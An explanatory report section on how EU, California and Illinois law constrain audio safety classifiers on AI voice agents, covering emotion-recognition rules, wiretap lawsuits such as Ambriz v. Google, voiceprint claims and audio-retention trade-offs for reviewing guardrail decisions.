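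Unlike Roblox, the assistant's developer can hold back speech until it passes a check, but the classifier would then have to work on much shorter clips. Liu and colleagues discarded training clips under one second because they contained too little meaning to judge, and Roblox doesn't publish accuracy by clip length. A developer would have to measure accuracy on clips of two or three seconds before using such a classifier to decide what a caller hears.

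## Recording and biometric law: what an audio monitor may hear and keep

The law regulates the use of a voice more strictly than the use of words, which affects any classifier that works on sound, such as Roblox's. Suppose a travel company has an AI voice agent that answers calls from Europe and the United States, and another company supplies its guardrail. The guardrail uses detectors like those in AudioGuard to estimate from the voice whether the caller is a child, whether they are the account holder and whether they are in distress. If the distress score is high, the agent transfers the call to a human employee. The system stores the audio of every call so reviewers can check the guardrail's decisions.

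### What counts as emotion recognition in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data here means anything software derives from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their voice, even if it doesn't reveal who they are.

Whether the distress check falls under this definition therefore depends on its input. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a system that infers emotions from written text, which doesn't count because it uses no biometric data. The check is doing emotion recognition if it infers distress from a trembling voice, but probably not if it finds "I can't go on" in a transcript.

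Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions either. A detector for slurred speech could therefore fall outside the definition, but a "distress" score that combines pain with fear probably wouldn't.

The definition of an emotion recognition system is harder to apply to the voice agent itself. A native audio model receives the caller's tone whether or not the company uses it. If the company instructs the model to speak gently when a caller sounds upset, inferring emotions becomes part of the system's purpose. Without such an instruction, the company can more easily argue that the system doesn't meet the definition.

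Of the other two estimates, sorting callers into children and adults by voice is biometric categorisation, and comparing a caller's voice with the account holder's stored voice is verification. The AI Act leaves verification out of its high-risk list, but the EU's general data protection law still restricts it, and the company would normally need the account holder's explicit consent.

### The caller and the employee

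The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which don't bind the courts, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' emotions. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* adds that tracking customers falls outside the ban only if the system doesn't track employees' emotions at the same time.

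The travel company could break this condition by accident. The caller is the only human on the line while talking to the AI agent, but after the transfer to an employee, a detector that processes the mixed audio will score the employee's voice as well. The company can prevent this by analysing only the caller's audio channel, if its phone system keeps the two sides separate, or by switching the detector off at the transfer.

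The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace applies both to employers that use such systems and to companies that sell them, and it covers the whole employment relationship from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that an employer may still use these tools for an employee's personal training if the HR department doesn't get the data and the results can't affect assessment or promotion.

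The safety exception probably wouldn't cover a detector that tracks employees' stress throughout a shift. It is more likely to cover a system that calls for help when an employee sounds physically threatened.

A manager might also rank employees by how angry their callers sound. That ranking doesn't infer the employees' emotions, so the ban may not apply, but AI that evaluates workers' performance counts as high-risk under a separate part of the AI Act.

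In education, whether the ban applies depends on the setting as well as the technology. A school may not use a voice tutor that infers whether pupils are bored, but CMS lists emotion detection in an online language course among the uses the ban doesn't cover.

### Notice first, high-risk duties later

The travel company may monitor its callers' emotions, but it has to tell them. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission justifies it on the grounds that emotion recognition and biometric categorisation increasingly happen without people's knowledge. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the organisation using the system must inform people by the time they are first exposed to it. The announcement "this call may be recorded" is probably not enough, because it doesn't mention that the system estimates callers' emotions and age. The company should play a fuller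 announcement, preferably a prepared recording, before it starts the detectors.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that disclosing an unlawful use doesn't make it lawful. An employer that tells employees about an emotion detector is still subject to the workplace ban, and a company that tells callers about one still needs a legal basis under data protection law.

The AI Act also classes any emotion recognition it doesn't ban as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built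 into products that have their own safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a grace period that generally lasts until their design changes significantly.

It is less certain whether the age estimate counts as high-risk. The high-risk list covers biometric categorisation only by sensitive or protected characteristics, and lawyers could argue about whether being a child is one.

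Until December 2027, a company can use a distress detector on its customers without meeting the AI Act's accuracy requirements, provided it tells them about the detector and complies with data protection law. The postponement doesn't allow a company to score its employees with a detector, because the Act's workplace ban already applies.

### California: when the supplier becomes an eavesdropper

US federal law generally allows recording a call if one party consents. California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is stricter. Section 632 requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and Section 631 prohibits wiretapping, which includes learning the contents of a call in transit without consent.

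Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) explains that the wiretapping rule exempts the parties to a call, and that a plaintiff can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving a loss. If 10,000 California calls each counted as one violation, the claim would be at least $50 million.

The travel company is a party to the call. Whether its guardrail supplier shares the party exemption depends on which of two tests a court uses. The extension test treats the supplier as the company's tool, like a tape recorder, unless the supplier uses the data for its own purposes. The capability test treats the supplier as a third party if it could use the data that way, "regardless of whether or not it actually did so," as quoted in Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

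The best-known case, *Ambriz v. Google LLC*, concerns Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which businesses use to answer calls with a virtual agent or to give human agents live transcripts and suggestions. The callers who sued said they had never agreed to Google transcribing or analysing their calls. In June 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed their first complaint but let them amend it.

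In February 2025 the court let the amended case proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) goes through the main arguments:

- The court chose the capability test. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business customer gave permission, and that was enough to make the claim plausible.
- Google argued that its software had done the listening, and software isn't a "person" under the law. The court answered that Google is a legal person and had acted through its technology.
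- Google argued that the callers hadn't shown an interception in transit. The court pointed to their allegations that the product transcribed calls and identified the caller's intent in real time.

The last point matters for any live guardrail, because a check must analyse the call as it happens to stop a harmful sentence. Deleting the audio a second later doesn't undo that analysis. Reviewing stored recordings after the call might not count as interception in transit, but it comes too late to protect the caller.

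The case has since gone better for Google. In June 2026 Google argued that its business customers had told callers about recording and outside providers (MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). The callers replied that Google couldn't rely on consent given to other companies (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026).

On 22 October the court sent to arbitration the claims of people who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover. National Law Review's *Google Arbitration Victory in CIPA Litigation* adds that the court held that plaintiffs must establish lack of consent, which makes the privacy policies of the businesses they called relevant. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* that the claims about calls to Home Depot were dismissed.

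Other courts have focused on what the supplier does with the recordings. Otter.ai's assistant records and transcribes online meetings, and the plaintiffs allege that the company also trains its models on them. In August 2026 a court ruling on a motion to dismiss allowed the wiretapping claims to proceed because of that alleged use. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Otter is an eavesdropper, although National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?* presents it as a holding that Otter is one.

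A ruling about the call-analysis company Invoca involves technology even closer to the travel company's guardrail. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the court found allegations of undisclosed phrase-spotting, AI conversation analysis and sentiment detection enough to plead eavesdropping.

A federal court in Illinois reached a different result under the federal Wiretap Act. A patient sued the dental services company Heartland Dental and its phone provider, RingCentral, whose AI transcribed calls. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Answers The Phone* (2026) explains that the court considered transcription a core part of RingCentral's service, so the Act's exception for the ordinary course of business applied. The patient then amended her complaint, alleging that the AI tools were an optional extra and that RingCentral trained its models on patients' calls. If courts accept that distinction, a guardrail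 built into a phone service could be easier to defend than one sold as an add-on.

Phone-ordering systems for restaurants have led to similar lawsuits. Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* describes one against ConverseNow. The company argued that callers don't expect a pizza order to be private, but the court noted that the caller had also given her name, address and card details. Holland & Knight's *The Wave Continues To Build* covers a newer complaint against SoundHound under section 632.7, which protects mobile and cordless calls even if they aren't confidential.

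| Case | Latest step reported | What that step decided |
|---|---|---|
| SoundHound | Complaint, July 2026 | Nothing; these are allegations |
| ConverseNow | Motion to dismiss denied, August 2025 | The claims are plausible enough to continue |
| Invoca | Ruling on the complaint, by May 2026 | The same |
| Otter.ai | Motion to dismiss partly denied, August 2026 | The same for the wiretapping claims |
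| Heartland Dental | Complaint dismissed in January 2026, then amended | The first version failed under federal law |
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Arbitration and dismissal, October 2026 | Three plaintiffs must go to arbitration; the Home Depot claims failed |

None of these rulings followed a trial, so they show which claims can get past the first stage but not which guardrails are legal. For now, the travel company's safest course is to tell callers that an outside supplier analyses their voices, and to get their agreement before the analysis starts. Its contract should also forbid the supplier from using the audio for anything else. That ban is a good defence under the extension test, but under the capability test it would be better if the supplier never received audio it could reuse.

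### Illinois: when a recording becomes a voiceprint

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) protects "voiceprints" but doesn't define them. Where it applies, a company must tell people in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and get a written release. An announcement at the start of a call is not a written release. The company must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

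The main dispute is whether an ordinary recording can be a voiceprint. In *Delgado v. Meta*, a user sued over audio from Facebook and Messenger. Meta argued that a recording identifies nobody until software turns it into a description of the speaker's voice and compares that with data from a known person. It said it had done neither with her recordings. Judge Illston disagreed that this settled the matter. Biometric Update's *Meta loses bid to end BIPA voiceprint suit as case moves forward* reports that she asked whether the data could identify a person, not whether Meta had used them to do so.

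The plaintiff's expert said that Meta stored voice data in systems linked to user accounts and had technology that could recognise speakers. She also compared the voices in ten messages from the plaintiff's account to show how Meta could match the most frequent speaker to the account holder. Meta replied that a user can upload other people's voices, or recordings with no voice at all. Judge Illston declined to decide the case without a trial (summary judgment) because the facts were disputed. She did not find that Meta had collected voiceprints. A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action was set for 18 December 2026.

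For the travel company, the identity check is the clearest problem because it needs a stored description of each account holder's voice. The age estimate may also create such a description. AudioGuard's sound detector uses an encoder designed to tell speakers apart, so a similar guardrail computes identifying data even if it outputs only "child" or "adult." It is uncertain whether a court would count data that exist for a fraction of a second. A distress score of 0.7 does not identify the caller, but under Illston's reasoning the stored recording of the call could, if the company links it to an account and has the technology to match voices.

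Meta won a different case in September 2026 because the plaintiff, Robinson, had accepted terms that covered the use of voice recordings to identify users. Biometric Update's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* stresses that the ruling concerned a California law on computer access. The judge didn't decide whether Meta makes voiceprints or whether its terms would satisfy a biometric law. Many callers, such as a child using a parent's phone, also haven't accepted any terms. The travel company could avoid most of the voiceprint problem by confirming identity with a code.

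### What to keep, and for how long

Stored audio is useful for safety. If a caller complains that the agent ignored a plea for help, a recording can show what happened more reliably than a transcript. Reviewers can also use recordings to check whether an alarm was justified and to test new detectors on old calls.

European law encourages some of this work. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans certain systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material, including audio, if their providers lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list runtime guardrails, content filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards, but add that any follow-up on misuse must comply with privacy law. They also let more companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. That could help the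 travel company check whether its guardrail raises more false alarms for callers of a certain ethnic origin.

Storing the audio also puts callers at risk. It may contain card numbers, a medical emergency or the voice of someone else in the room, and a thief could use it to clone a voice. Human review also exposes private conversations to strangers. Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle claims that its voice assistant had recorded people who hadn't activated it and that some recordings had gone to outside contractors. A court approved the settlement in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Hey Google, That'll Be 68 Million!*. The settlement isn't a finding that Google broke the law.

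The travel company could limit what it keeps in three ways:

| Arrangement | What reviewers can still check | What evidence they lose | Legal risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete audio after 30 days | Recent alarms and complaints | Late complaints, slow changes over months, old calls for testing | Consent and voiceprint rules still apply |
| Run the check on the caller's device and send only alarms | When an alarm occurred | The sound behind the alarm, and every missed case | Emotion rules still apply, but the supplier needn't receive audio |
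| Analyse the call live and store only scores | Which rule fired, and when | Whether the score was right | The live analysis may still count as interception |

Checking the audio on the caller's device is the strongest answer to the capability test, because a supplier that never receives the audio can't reuse it. A classifier as small as VoiceSHIELD runs fast enough on a laptop. But this requires an app, so it doesn't work for someone calling from an ordinary phone, and a caller who wants to get around the guardrail could alter the software. The company could instead run the detector on its own servers, which keeps the audio from the supplier but not from the company.

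Scores take little space to store and reveal far less than a recording. Suppose the log contains the entry "child 0.82, distress 0.41, no action." If the company later lowers the distress threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, it can count how many past calls would have triggered an alarm, but it can't tell how many of those callers were in distress. A technical fault would also be hard to notice, because scores from corrupted audio, like that in Stewart and colleagues' study, could look normal.

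The AI Act's high-risk rules will require companies to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Companies could meet much of that duty by logging scores, software versions and actions, without storing months of audio.

Keeping audio only briefly is useful for checking alarms but much less useful for finding missed cases. Suppose a company gets 100,000 calls a month, 100 of them from people in real danger. The guardrail flags 80 of these and 1,000 harmless calls. If the company keeps only flagged audio, reviewers can work out that 7% of the alarms were justified, but they can't find the 20 callers the guardrail missed. If they also check 1,000 random calls from the other 98,920, they will find 0.2 missed cases on average, with an 82% chance of finding none. To find ten, they would have to check about half of all unflagged calls.

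Storing everything for longer would help only if somebody reviewed a huge number of private conversations. The company can do better by keeping flagged calls and those just below the threshold for a few weeks, storing scores for the rest, and saving a call's audio as soon as someone complains. To measure missed cases, it can use recordings from people who have agreed to share them, as OpenAI did for GPT-Live. These recordings will probably include too few of the calls that matter most, because someone who called in a crisis is unlikely to let strangers listen to the call.
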